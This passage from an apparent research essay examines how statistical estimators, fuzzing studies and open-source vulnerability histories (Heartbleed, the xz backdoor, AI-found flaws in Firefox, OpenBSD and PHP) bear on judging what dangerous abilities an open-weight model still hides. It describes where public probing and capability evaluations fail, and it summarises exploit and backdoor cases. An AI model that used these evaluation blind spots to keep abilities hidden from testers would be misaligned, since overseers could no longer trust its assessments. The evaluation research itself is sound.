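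The calculation assumes that the second team was as likely to find an ability the first team missed as one it found. This is rarely true, because some abilities are easier for both teams to find, and the more obvious these are, the more complete the search looks. For example, a model might have 100 kinds of ability, 20 of them easy to find and 80 hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 26 kinds, with 17 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 40. The teams have found 35 between them, so they conclude that about five remain, when the true number is 65.

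*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found this kind of overlap among AI agents looking for security flaws. The four best agents, one of them running GLM 5.3, each found about three in four of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, any three together would have missed fewer than one in fifty, but the top three together missed about one in ten. The four weaker agents found only one flaw that the top four had missed, and none of the eight found the remaining 23. Human probers presumably have more varied habits than language models trained on similar text, but they increasingly use those same models to probe.

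Copying has a similar effect. If the second team reads the first team's blog and adds ten discoveries from it to its own list, the lists have 30 and 35 kinds, with 25 in common. The formula then gives 42, so only two kinds seem to remain unseen. Competition has the opposite effect, because researchers who want credit avoid what others have published. If the original teams had divided the work so that their lists shared only three kinds, the estimate would have been 250. People probing an open model both copy and avoid one another, and the overlap between their lists doesn't show which effect is larger.

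### Planted abilities

In fault seeding, a tester plants known faults in a program and counts how many of them other people find. Before releasing a model, a developer could similarly train it to have 20 harmless but obscure abilities, such as fluency in an invented programming language. Suppose the public then finds 8 of these 20 abilities, or 40%, and 12 abilities that were not planted. Assuming it has also found 40% of the unplanted abilities, there are 12/0.4 = 30 of them, of which 18 remain unseen.

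Twenty planted abilities give only a rough estimate. Finding 8 of 20 is compatible with a true discovery rate from about 19% to 64%, which puts the total number of real abilities between 19 and 63. The more serious difficulty is planting abilities that are as hard to find as the real ones. If the real abilities are half as easy to find as the planted ones, the total is 60 instead of 30.

Unlike the other methods, fault seeding is useful even when the public has found no dangerous ability, because it measures how likely an ability is to stay hidden. If the public missed 12 of the 20 planted abilities, a comparable dangerous one would have had about a 60% chance of being missed too. The absence of reports would then reduce a 20% prior only to about 13%. If the public had found 19 of the 20, it would reduce the prior to about 1%. A single experiment could thus replace most of the guesswork about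 λ and u, but not all of it. People have no reason to conceal a harmless ability, so the experiment wouldn't measure how much secrecy and caution keep dangerous ones out of public view.

### Where one kind ends and another begins

Abilities have no agreed boundaries, whereas insects belong to species whether or not anyone has sorted them. Writing an exploit for a web browser could count as one ability or as dozens, one for each combination of flaw type and browser, and that choice can determine the estimate of how many abilities remain unseen.

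*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short pieces of text sampled from language models by how many words they shared, and the estimated number of kinds depended heavily on the threshold for grouping. When two pieces had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary, nearly every piece was its own kind and the number of kinds seemed unlimited. When the threshold was a quarter, the same data gave totals between about 191 and 550, depending on the task.

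One answer is to group problems by what someone would do about them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) had a language model sort failures into groups by a mitigation criterion, presumably so that failures with the same remedy would count as one kind. It also derives an upper bound on the probability of an unseen failure, and the bound stays valid whenever the tester stops. Such a bound would suit public use, which has no planned end. An assessor of published weights could group dangerous abilities by the defence they call for, so that two exploits stopped by the same software patch would count as one kind. The assessor would need to fix the grouping rule before looking at the reports, because a rule chosen afterwards could be picked to make it look as if nearly all of the model's dangerous abilities had been found, or very few.

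### How far ahead a sample can predict

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species two more years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer that Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later derived. It alternately adds and subtracts the columns of Corbet's table:

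118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75 new species.

For a future search t times as large as the past one, the formula becomes

new kinds ≈ t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …

The estimate comes from the chance that a species is missed in the first search but caught in the next, which lasts t times as long. For a species that Corbet would expect to catch m times in two years, that chance is e^(−m) × (1 − e^(−tm)). When this is expanded as a series in powers of t and summed over all species, the coefficients are the expected numbers of species caught once, twice, three times and so on in the first search, with alternating signs.

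The formula works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the powers of t dominate the estimate. For four more years of trapping (t = 2), the formula gives 8,388 new species from the 15 columns of Corbet's table, which contains only 435 species. Without the last column, which holds six species, the estimate is minus 188,220.

Statisticians can stabilize the formula by giving less weight to the later columns, though this introduces some bias. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the best versions of this method predict accurately for t up to roughly the logarithm of n, and that no method can extend that range by more than a constant factor. This limit exists because kinds too rare to have appeared in the first sample have almost no effect on the counts, so two models could differ enormously in such abilities and still produce nearly the same 1,000 reports.

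The range of a reliable estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports, so extending it takes far more evidence. In their result, the squared error, measured relative to the number of new observations, falls roughly as n^(−1/t), where n is the number of original reports and t is how far ahead the estimate looks, as a multiple of n. Suppose an assessor wants a typical error of no more than a tenth of the new observations. Ignoring constants, they can look ahead about 1.5 times the size of the original sample with 1,000 reports, and three times with a million.

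If probing continues at a steady pace, 1,000 reports from a model's first six months would therefore support a forecast for about the next nine months. But the weights will stay public for much longer, and people are likely to probe them harder as computing gets cheaper.

### Lessons from fuzzing

Software testers have tried these methods on a large scale. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google's fuzzing service was already running about ten trillion inputs a day in 2018. A fuzzer often runs for a week without finding a vulnerability, and the tester has to judge how strongly that suggests none remain.

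*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like sampling species in ecology. Each input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. Even if no input has caused a crash, the tester can count the paths that only one input has taken and use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input takes a new path. If the tester's classification is fine enough, an input that reveals a new bug also counts as a new species. The chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, Böhme's term for the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. In tests on six open-source programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the runs went on.

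The same approach would let an assessor use harmless discoveries to judge how likely dangerous ones are. If the next report about a model has a 2% chance of describing any new ability, it has at most a 2% chance of describing a new dangerous one.

The limit holds for one more input from the same fuzzer. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), it covers an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. An attacker with a better tool draws from a different population. In the study of AI agents that hunt for security flaws, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed with the same harness and reasoning effort, and missed only four that the predecessor had found. Even an accurate estimate of the older agent's missing mass would not have applied to the newer one.

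Estimates can also be too low when the search gradually improves. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variations on it, so each discovery leads to others and the chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard formulas substantially underestimate the risk because they assume this chance stays constant. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might be stopping orders of magnitude too early.

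People who probe open models build on one another's prompts and harnesses. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study a related case, in which an AI system retrains on its own discoveries. They show that Good–Turing then measures only how varied the current batch of results is, not how much remains undiscovered overall. Applying it to one month's reports, which were produced with that month's tools, would have the same limitation.

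Estimates of the total number of species did worse than estimates of the next discovery. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven estimators of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. In ffmpeg, a video program, the fuzzer had covered 15,296 blocks of code after a day, and estimates of the eventual total ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week it had covered 22,555 blocks, more than any of those estimates, and the new estimates ranged from 22,685 to 75,424. The paper uses the term "false peaks" for estimates that turn out to be too low.

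Adaptive search can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also treated the week's results as a fixed population and resampled from it at random, which removes the effect of learning. The estimators still gave almost no information about the total until the search was within about a factor of ten of completion. They did well on five tiny programs where a fuzzer could reach everything, but a language model is much more like ffmpeg than like those programs.

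The same study plotted the progress of week-long runs on 32 programs and found no sign that discoveries were coming to an end for 31 of them. On most programs, each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same number of new branches of code. This curve seems to flatten on an ordinary chart because each tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the one before. If discoveries about a model follow this pattern, people will find as many new abilities between months 1 and 10 as between months 10 and 100. A drop in new reports would then not indicate that the model has few abilities left to find.

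Some researchers suggest waiting to estimate until the fuzzer has seen as many things once as twice, because they think its learning from earlier inputs has little effect by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this, partly on artificial programs whose true totals are known. In the illustrative example, the public has seen 20 kinds once and 10 twice, so it hasn't reached that point.

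Some errors make testers overestimate what remains unseen. One input can open up a region of a program and reveal hundreds of new pieces of code at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an imaginary program in which the hundredth input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain a singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method had about a fifth of Good–Turing's median error. Reports about models need the same correction. If 15 of the 20 abilities seen once came from a single long blog post, only six reports contain anything unique, and the missing mass is about 0.6% instead of 2%.

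### Counting what a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these methods to language models directly. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against reference works such as Wikipedia and a medical database, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how often each item came up. A smoothed version of the butterfly formula then estimated how many more items would appear in 100 times as many answers. Some of the results were:

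| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, though some results in the table lie well outside that range. Including unseen knowledge also changed how the models ranked. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o repeated the rarer ones less often and had the higher estimated total.

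The result supports the suspicion that a model can do more than it has shown, even after tens of thousands of requests. The totals are much less trustworthy. When the researchers hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions were close, but these tests went only up to t = 3, while the totals use t = 100. No method can be reliable for every distribution when t is well above the logarithm of n, which is about 13 for the 600,000 requested theorems.

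Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because their estimates level off at around t = 80. But their formula uses only items seen up to six, eight or ten times, and any such cut-off makes it approach a fixed number as t grows, whatever the data. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that the model has run out of theorems.

The table's estimates also imply, implausibly, that DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, knows 241 theorems while the smallest Llama model knows 1,331. More likely, DeepSeek-V3 gives much the same list each time. If so, the method measures how much a model's answers vary under one prompt, and a model that answers consistently appears to know little beyond what it has already listed. Clearer instructions and sampling with more randomness raised both the number of items seen and the estimated total, so even for a single model the estimate depends on the prompt and sampling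 settings.

Theorems and diseases are also among the easiest things to count, because they have names that anyone can look up. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem is different from understanding it, and that a machine would struggle even to identify which techniques a proof uses. Dangerous capabilities are more like proof techniques, because they combine several skills and are often hard to verify.

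### The records an estimate would need

Existing collections of AI failures can't support these calculations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. One independent research site supplies the largest block of records, and a malware campaign counts as one incident however many victims it had. People seldom report cases in which a safeguard held. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that the lists of language-model failures it draws on give a final number of types but don't show how that number grew as people examined more failures.

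Before applying any estimator to public probing, an assessor would need the following.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures | Without it there is no n for attempts, only for published reports |
| Repeat discoveries, with dates | They distinguish kinds seen once from kinds seen often, and show whether discovery is slowing |
| Who searched, and what they had already read | Capture–recapture fails if teams copy or avoid one another |
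| The exact weights, harness, fine-tuning and budget | Each combination is a different population |
| A rule for separating kinds, fixed in advance | The total can change severalfold with the rule |
| A check on each claimed success | False reports look like rare discoveries |

Capture–recapture might also be used to estimate how many records are missing, with two incomplete logs in place of two teams, but few people who run downloaded weights keep even one log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tries this approach for AI agents, using only synthetic data, and sets out six conditions for it to work.

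A smaller group could keep proper records. If 200 volunteers with varied skills each made 50 logged attempts on a newly released model, without seeing one another's results until the end, they would produce a record of 10,000 attempts, including repeats and failures. They could share their totals with little risk, because Good–Turing and Chao1 require only the number of attempts and the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. A trusted organiser would need enough detail to decide which discoveries were the same, but nobody would have to publish a working exploit or a recipe.

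The estimate would apply only to people who search the way the volunteers do. The organiser could test the formula by using the first 5,000 attempts to predict how many new kinds the other 5,000 contain. If the formula fails this test, there is no reason to trust its prediction for next year.

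## What open-source software shows about many eyes

Programmers have read and tested open-source software for decades, and they keep dated records of the flaws they find. Those records show how long a serious flaw can go undiscovered when anyone is free to look for it.

The programmer Eric Raymond coined the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" in the late 1990s. In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he also made the more careful claim that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will pin down almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

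Linus's law depends on testers having different tools and habits of thought, so that a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who finds the hardest bug easy. But Raymond was thinking of people who could read the source code and had chosen to work on it. He wrote that users who don't know the code tend to report only symptoms and seldom explain how to reproduce them. Most users of an open-weight model are closer to this second group.

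Raymond argued that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed under undiscovered bugs, because so many people were changing such a complex system. Instead, machines ran Linux for months or years without stopping. This is good evidence about bugs that ordinary use triggers, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker sends the one input that exposes it.

### Whether reviewers run out of flaws

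If reviewers find most of the flaws in a program, discoveries in any one version should slow down as the supply shrinks. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, published in 2005, looked for this slowdown in a public database of vulnerabilities. He treated each release separately, because new releases bring new flaws. In the simplest model he considered, people find flaws at an expected rate of

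rate = N·b·e^(−bt),

where N is the number of flaws at release, b measures how quickly people find them, and t is time. A falling curve lets the analyst estimate N. A flat one means that the search has barely touched the supply. Rescorla mostly chose assumptions that favoured the flaw-hunters, and still could not exclude a constant rate over long periods. That doesn't show the rate was constant, because a few years of noisy data can hide a slow decline.

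Andy Ozment found a decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' careful audits. According to a note on his paper *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, a larger data set showed the decline starting later and running more slowly than he had first estimated. The larger study, which he published with Stuart Schechter in 2006, covered 15 releases over seven and a half years, during which people reported 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 62% were already in the code when the period began, and people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of them. Reports of these old flaws slowed from an estimated one every 20 days to one every 42. Their model implied that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws, leaving roughly 40.

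Reviewers gradually use up the stock of undiscovered flaws, but in one of the most carefully audited systems, the rate of discovery took more than seven years to halve. The estimate of 40 also assumes that future searchers will work much as past ones did.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) measured how long flaws last, from the code change that introduced them to the fix. Dating the origin of a single flaw is hard, so they used an automatic method that is accurate on average over a large sample. Across nearly 6,000 vulnerabilities in 11 projects, the average lifetime was about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw that had lasted ten years was about as likely to survive another year as a new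 flaw was.

These averages include only flaws that somebody eventually found. Rescorla warned of the same problem in his own data, which left out any flaw still undiscovered when the study ended. The true average is therefore longer, but nobody can tell from such data how much longer.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, give some idea of what extra people add. Thomas Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied 35 of them. A researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same product fell quickly after the first few, and higher rewards could not make up for the drop. New researchers kept finding flaws that earlier ones had missed, as Raymond would have predicted. But experienced researchers had good reason to leave for newly launched programmes, where easy-to-find flaws remained.

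People who probe models presumably move on in the same way. GLM-5.2 had been public for only two months when its successor appeared, and few people had much reason to keep testing it after that. Six months without a reported dangerous capability may therefore include only two months of serious testing.

### Secret flaws and second finders

Studies of secret flaws test public silence more directly, because we know there was something to find. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had built for flaws unknown to the public. Their 2017 report estimated that such an exploit and its flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about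 5.7% of the stockpile.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a higher figure the same year. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that someone else independently found 15–20% of them within a year. The two groups of flaws probably differed in difficulty. Exploit builders want flaws that others will miss, while bounty hunters often search the same popular products with similar tools.

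The table shows how much a lack of public reports would lower a 20% prior probability that a dangerous capability exists, if the capability were as hard for the public to find as these flaws were. For the first three rows, I assumed exponential lifetimes with the averages above.

| Flaws used for comparison | Length of silence | Chance that the public misses an existing flaw | 20% prior falls to |
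|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (average life two years) | 6 months | 78% | 16.3% |
| All 11 open-source projects (four years) | 6 months | 88% | 18.1% |
| OpenSSL (seven years) | 6 months | 93% | 18.9% |
| Flaws in the study by Herr, Schneier and Morris | 1 year | 80–85% | 16.7–17.5% |
| RAND's secret exploits | 1 year | 94% | 19.1% |

In every row, the absence of reports lowers the probability by less than four percentage points. A capability may well be easier to find than a software flaw, but anyone who treats months without a report as strong evidence has to argue that it is.

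Rediscovery also becomes far more likely when people know what to look for. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find an unpatched flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. The 2017 figures describe people searching without such a hint. If the same holds for models, a lack of confirmed reports is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability after a credible rumour of it than before, because by then many people will have tried to elicit it.

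### Anderson's symmetry

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, publishing a system's code makes it neither more nor less secure in the long run. He started from a result in reliability theory. If a large system has many flaws, some harder to find than others, and testers remove the ones they find, then after t hours of testing the remaining flaws cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. He then supposed that keeping the code secret makes every flaw c times harder to find.

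1. Testers who spend t hours on the closed system make only as much progress as they would in t/c hours on an open one.
2. An attacker who could read the code would therefore find the remaining flaws at a rate of K/(t/c), or cK/t, which is c times the rate for the open system.
3. The attacker can't read the code either and so works c times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t.

If secrecy makes flaws ten times harder to find, testers leave more of them in the closed system, but attackers also find them ten times more slowly. Anderson used this result to focus on what upsets the balance in practice. Suppliers may be slow to fix flaws, or users may be slow to install the fixes. Volunteers may prefer writing new features to checking old ones, so the t hours of testing never happen. Attackers may also search where testers don't.

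Even when both sides search equally well, a defender has to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Rescorla attributes this argument to Anderson too. Suppose a program contains a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. Defenders who search for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but they have only a 1% chance of having found the one the attacker found.

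Testers who find a dangerous capability in published weights cannot remove it, so the discovery doesn't help defenders in the way that finding a bug in open-source software does. Public probing can still help them by warning the owners of vulnerable software, who may use the same model to repair it.

### Heartbleed and xz

In March 2012 the OpenSSL project released a version with a missing check in a minor feature. Anyone could request up to 64 kilobytes of memory from a server running it, and that memory might contain passwords or encryption keys. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, affected about half a million secure websites, and nobody reported it for two years. Then Neel Mehta of Google, who was reviewing the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon, who were improving a testing tool, found it independently at almost the same time. The public learned of it in April 2014.

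Hundreds of millions of people had depended on that code, but very few had examined it. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer, combined with a tool that detects memory errors, could find Heartbleed in about six hours. The bug was shallow in Raymond's sense, but for two years nobody ran the right tool on the code and reported the bug publicly.

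The second case began with a deliberate attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. A step needed to activate it appeared only in the release packages, so people reading the project's public code repository would not have seen it.

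Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the compromised versions had reached some test editions of Linux but hardly any servers in regular use.

People often cite xz as a success for open source, and it partly was, because Freund could investigate without anyone's permission and take the code apart once he was suspicious. But he became suspicious only because the backdoor slowed things down, and he might not have noticed a more efficient one. Trying inputs would not have exposed it, because it responded only to the holder of the key. Heartbleed was visible to anyone who read the code, yet it lasted about twenty times as long, probably because it didn't disrupt anyone's work. A hidden ability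 in a model also causes no slowdown that would alert users.

### Old flaws and new searchers

In 2025, AI began to find software flaws that human reviewers had missed. That May, the security researcher Sean Heelan described running OpenAI's o3 100 times on Linux file-sharing code that contained a flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in eight runs, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed it in all 100. While reading o3's reports from a larger test, Heelan found another, previously unknown flaw.

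OpenSSL received far more money and scrutiny after Heartbleed, yet in January 2026 the project fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. Three had been in the code since 1998–2000.

Firefox shows the change in pace most clearly because its developer, Mozilla, publishes its fixes. Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. It had fixed only 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, so a forecast for April based on that pace would have been too low by a factor of about 17. Mythos Preview helped find 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity.

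Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes* describes a sample of the bugs. One had been in the code for 20 years and another for 15. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, could be triggered only by a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Running a line of code reveals a flaw only if the values passing through it trigger that flaw.

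Mozilla bases a high rating on dangerous symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already given up, and generally doesn't build exploits to check, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that somebody could have used the bug to take over a computer. The model was also only partly responsible for the jump. Mozilla says it also became much better at directing models and filtering their output, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

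Mozilla's earlier work held up in one respect. Over the years, researchers had reported several clever ways to escape the browser's sandbox by altering basic objects that its code relies on. Those few reports were enough for Mozilla to block the whole class of attacks by locking the objects by default. When AI models later tried this kind of attack, they failed.

Flaws have survived for decades even in OpenBSD, which is known for careful auditing. Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic says the search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The Hacker News (2026), in an article on OpenAI's security programme Daybreak, lists a second OpenBSD flaw that was 23 years old, along with 34 vulnerabilities in the related system FreeBSD. Judging by their ages, both OpenBSD flaws were introduced during the years that Ozment and Schechter studied and remained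 for two decades after that study.

These finds were part of large campaigns. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within months. Several partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, also sell closed software that the public cannot read, so that total is weaker evidence about many eyes than it seems. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar project with OpenAI that concentrates on open source. In its first week, dozens of engineers using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 repairs across 19 projects. They also had to discard many plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist.

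A smaller experiment shows how much the method matters. The security company Forescout gave eight AI models five attempts each at finding serious flaws in OpenNDS, a program for Wi-Fi login pages that its own analysts had already examined by hand. In one of the 40 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw that the analysts had missed. Forescout then tried a more elaborate AI system, which missed the flaw because its scanning tools could not follow data between two programming languages. More runs of that system would not have found the flaw, so the system's u for this flaw was 1.

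The table gives the finders of the main flaws for which a finder and a method are known.

| Software | What the search found | Finder | AI used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Twelve flaws, three of them more than 25 years old | AISLE | Its own system |
| Firefox | Hundreds of flaws, one of them 20 years old | Mozilla | Claude Mythos Preview and other models |
| FFmpeg | A 16-year-old flaw | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
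| OpenBSD | A 27-year-old flaw | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
| OpenNDS | A flaw that a manual review had missed | Forescout | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| PHP | A memory flaw with signs dating back years | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, separately | GPT-5.6 Sol at Calif; Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz's own tool at Wiz |

### The disclosures of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server, and companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). There were so many other serious disclosures around that time that people began to call it "Black October".

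For two years, PHP's developers relied on an argument from silence about the more important flaw, which arises when a web request reaches its memory limit at a particular moment. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, one of the security firms that found the flaw, traces the idea to 2004, when a researcher attacked PHP through the same memory limit. In 2020 someone reported an apparently harmless bug in which PHP ran out of memory and failed to clean up afterwards.

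The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that in 2024 PHP had its first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the auditors reported, a developer saw the first signs of the flaw. The team thought an attack might be possible but could not find a way to carry one out. Every fix they considered had drawbacks, and without a known attack, work on the fixes repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

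Earlier in 2026 the foundation had also helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos. That scan evidently did not produce a working attack, since the foundation dates its understanding of the flaw's full impact to the reports that began in August. Calif started its own audit on 30 July, expecting little because it believed every AI laboratory had already searched PHP thoroughly. Within days it had the beginnings of an attack, and it reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. In under a month, three teams had reported a flaw for which years of use, an outside audit and at least one earlier AI scan had produced no working attack.

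Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and other generally available tools, and that it considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. The company said that no model could find all bugs from simple prompts, "at least for now". Its researchers knew about the 2004 attack and asked the right questions. This partly supports Raymond, since the successful search depended on people with an unusual combination of knowledge and tools. It also shows why an assessor shouldn't be very reassured when a strong model scans a program once and finds nothing.

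The finders of the main PHP flaw demonstrated a full attack on one common type of server with default settings. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the two flaws four days before the patches came out. Some people doubt that AI made as much difference as the headlines implied. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, describes critics who say that language models often produce exploits that work only under unrealistic assumptions. The demonstrated attack means this criticism doesn't apply to the main PHP flaw, but it is fair for many AI reports. Since July, PHP's security team has worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

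In the same month, GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw affected releases going back 12 years. Its age is evidence against the many-eyes argument, whether or not AI found it.

Lambert points to an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and expects it to take a long time to level off. If AI had only sped up the discovery of flaws that people were about to find anyway, most flaws in the backlog should have been recent. The 15- to 27-year-old flaws suggest that the older methods missed certain kinds of flaw, and that more use would not have fixed this. In the terms used for models, λ for these flaws stayed low for decades and then rose sharply when the method changed.

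### Where the comparison with models fails

Software flaws are in some ways easier to find than a model's abilities. Mehta found Heartbleed by reading code, and AI reviewers mostly work the same way. Nobody can yet read a model's weights like that, so someone as curious as Freund who noticed a model behaving suspiciously could not have found the cause by reading them.

Software testers can also leave a fuzzer running unattended for weeks, because a crash makes the failure obvious. People probing models often lack such a signal, because a machine can check only some dangerous answers, such as exploits.

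Other differences favour public use of models. Finding Heartbleed required understanding the C programming language and some encryption, or at least being able to run specialised tools, whereas anybody can question a model in plain language. A chemist, a locksmith and a teenager know different things, and any of them can stumble on a question that no professional tester thought to ask. Raymond's argument from variety may therefore suit models better than it suited the software he wrote about, at least for abilities that show up in a short conversation.

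A dangerous capability is also usually accompanied by related skills, while a software flaw can be isolated. The faulty line in FFmpeg worked correctly until it received particular numbers, and there was no sign of the problem elsewhere in the program. A model that can build a browser exploit will normally also be good at debugging and reading unfamiliar code. Users will notice those skills within days, so they can suspect the dangerous ability before anyone has demonstrated it. If a model is poor at ordinary programming even with a good harness, that is stronger evidence that it is poor at hacking than a lack of reported exploits is.

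I therefore expect the public to find a model's hacking abilities considerably faster than it found flaws in OpenSSL. I see no similar reason to expect quick discovery of abilities in laboratory biology, because ordinary use requires few of the skills that laboratory biology does.

Methods for probing models also improve much faster than methods for reviewing code did. OpenBSD's reviewers had more than two decades before a new kind of search outperformed them, while people who probe models get better harnesses and training recipes every few months. Whenever one of these appears, an assessor should restart the count of months without a dangerous discovery, and give the earlier months little weight as evidence about capabilities that only the new method can reveal.

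## What directed elicitation finds after release

Published weights don't change, so anything a new method elicits from a model could have been elicited on the day of its release. We can measure the elicitation gap by putting more effort into a widely used model than its users do and comparing our results with theirs. The gap bears directly on u, because when nobody has tried a method, all probers can fail for the same reason.

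### A prompt that took 20 months

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a hosted model, in May 2020. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. It was visibly poor at arithmetic word problems. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gives the model a few worked examples that spell out the steps before the answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on a standard set of primary-school problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. OpenAI had trained that version further since 2020, but Google's PaLM, which had no such further training, also improved, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Four months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score on another set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

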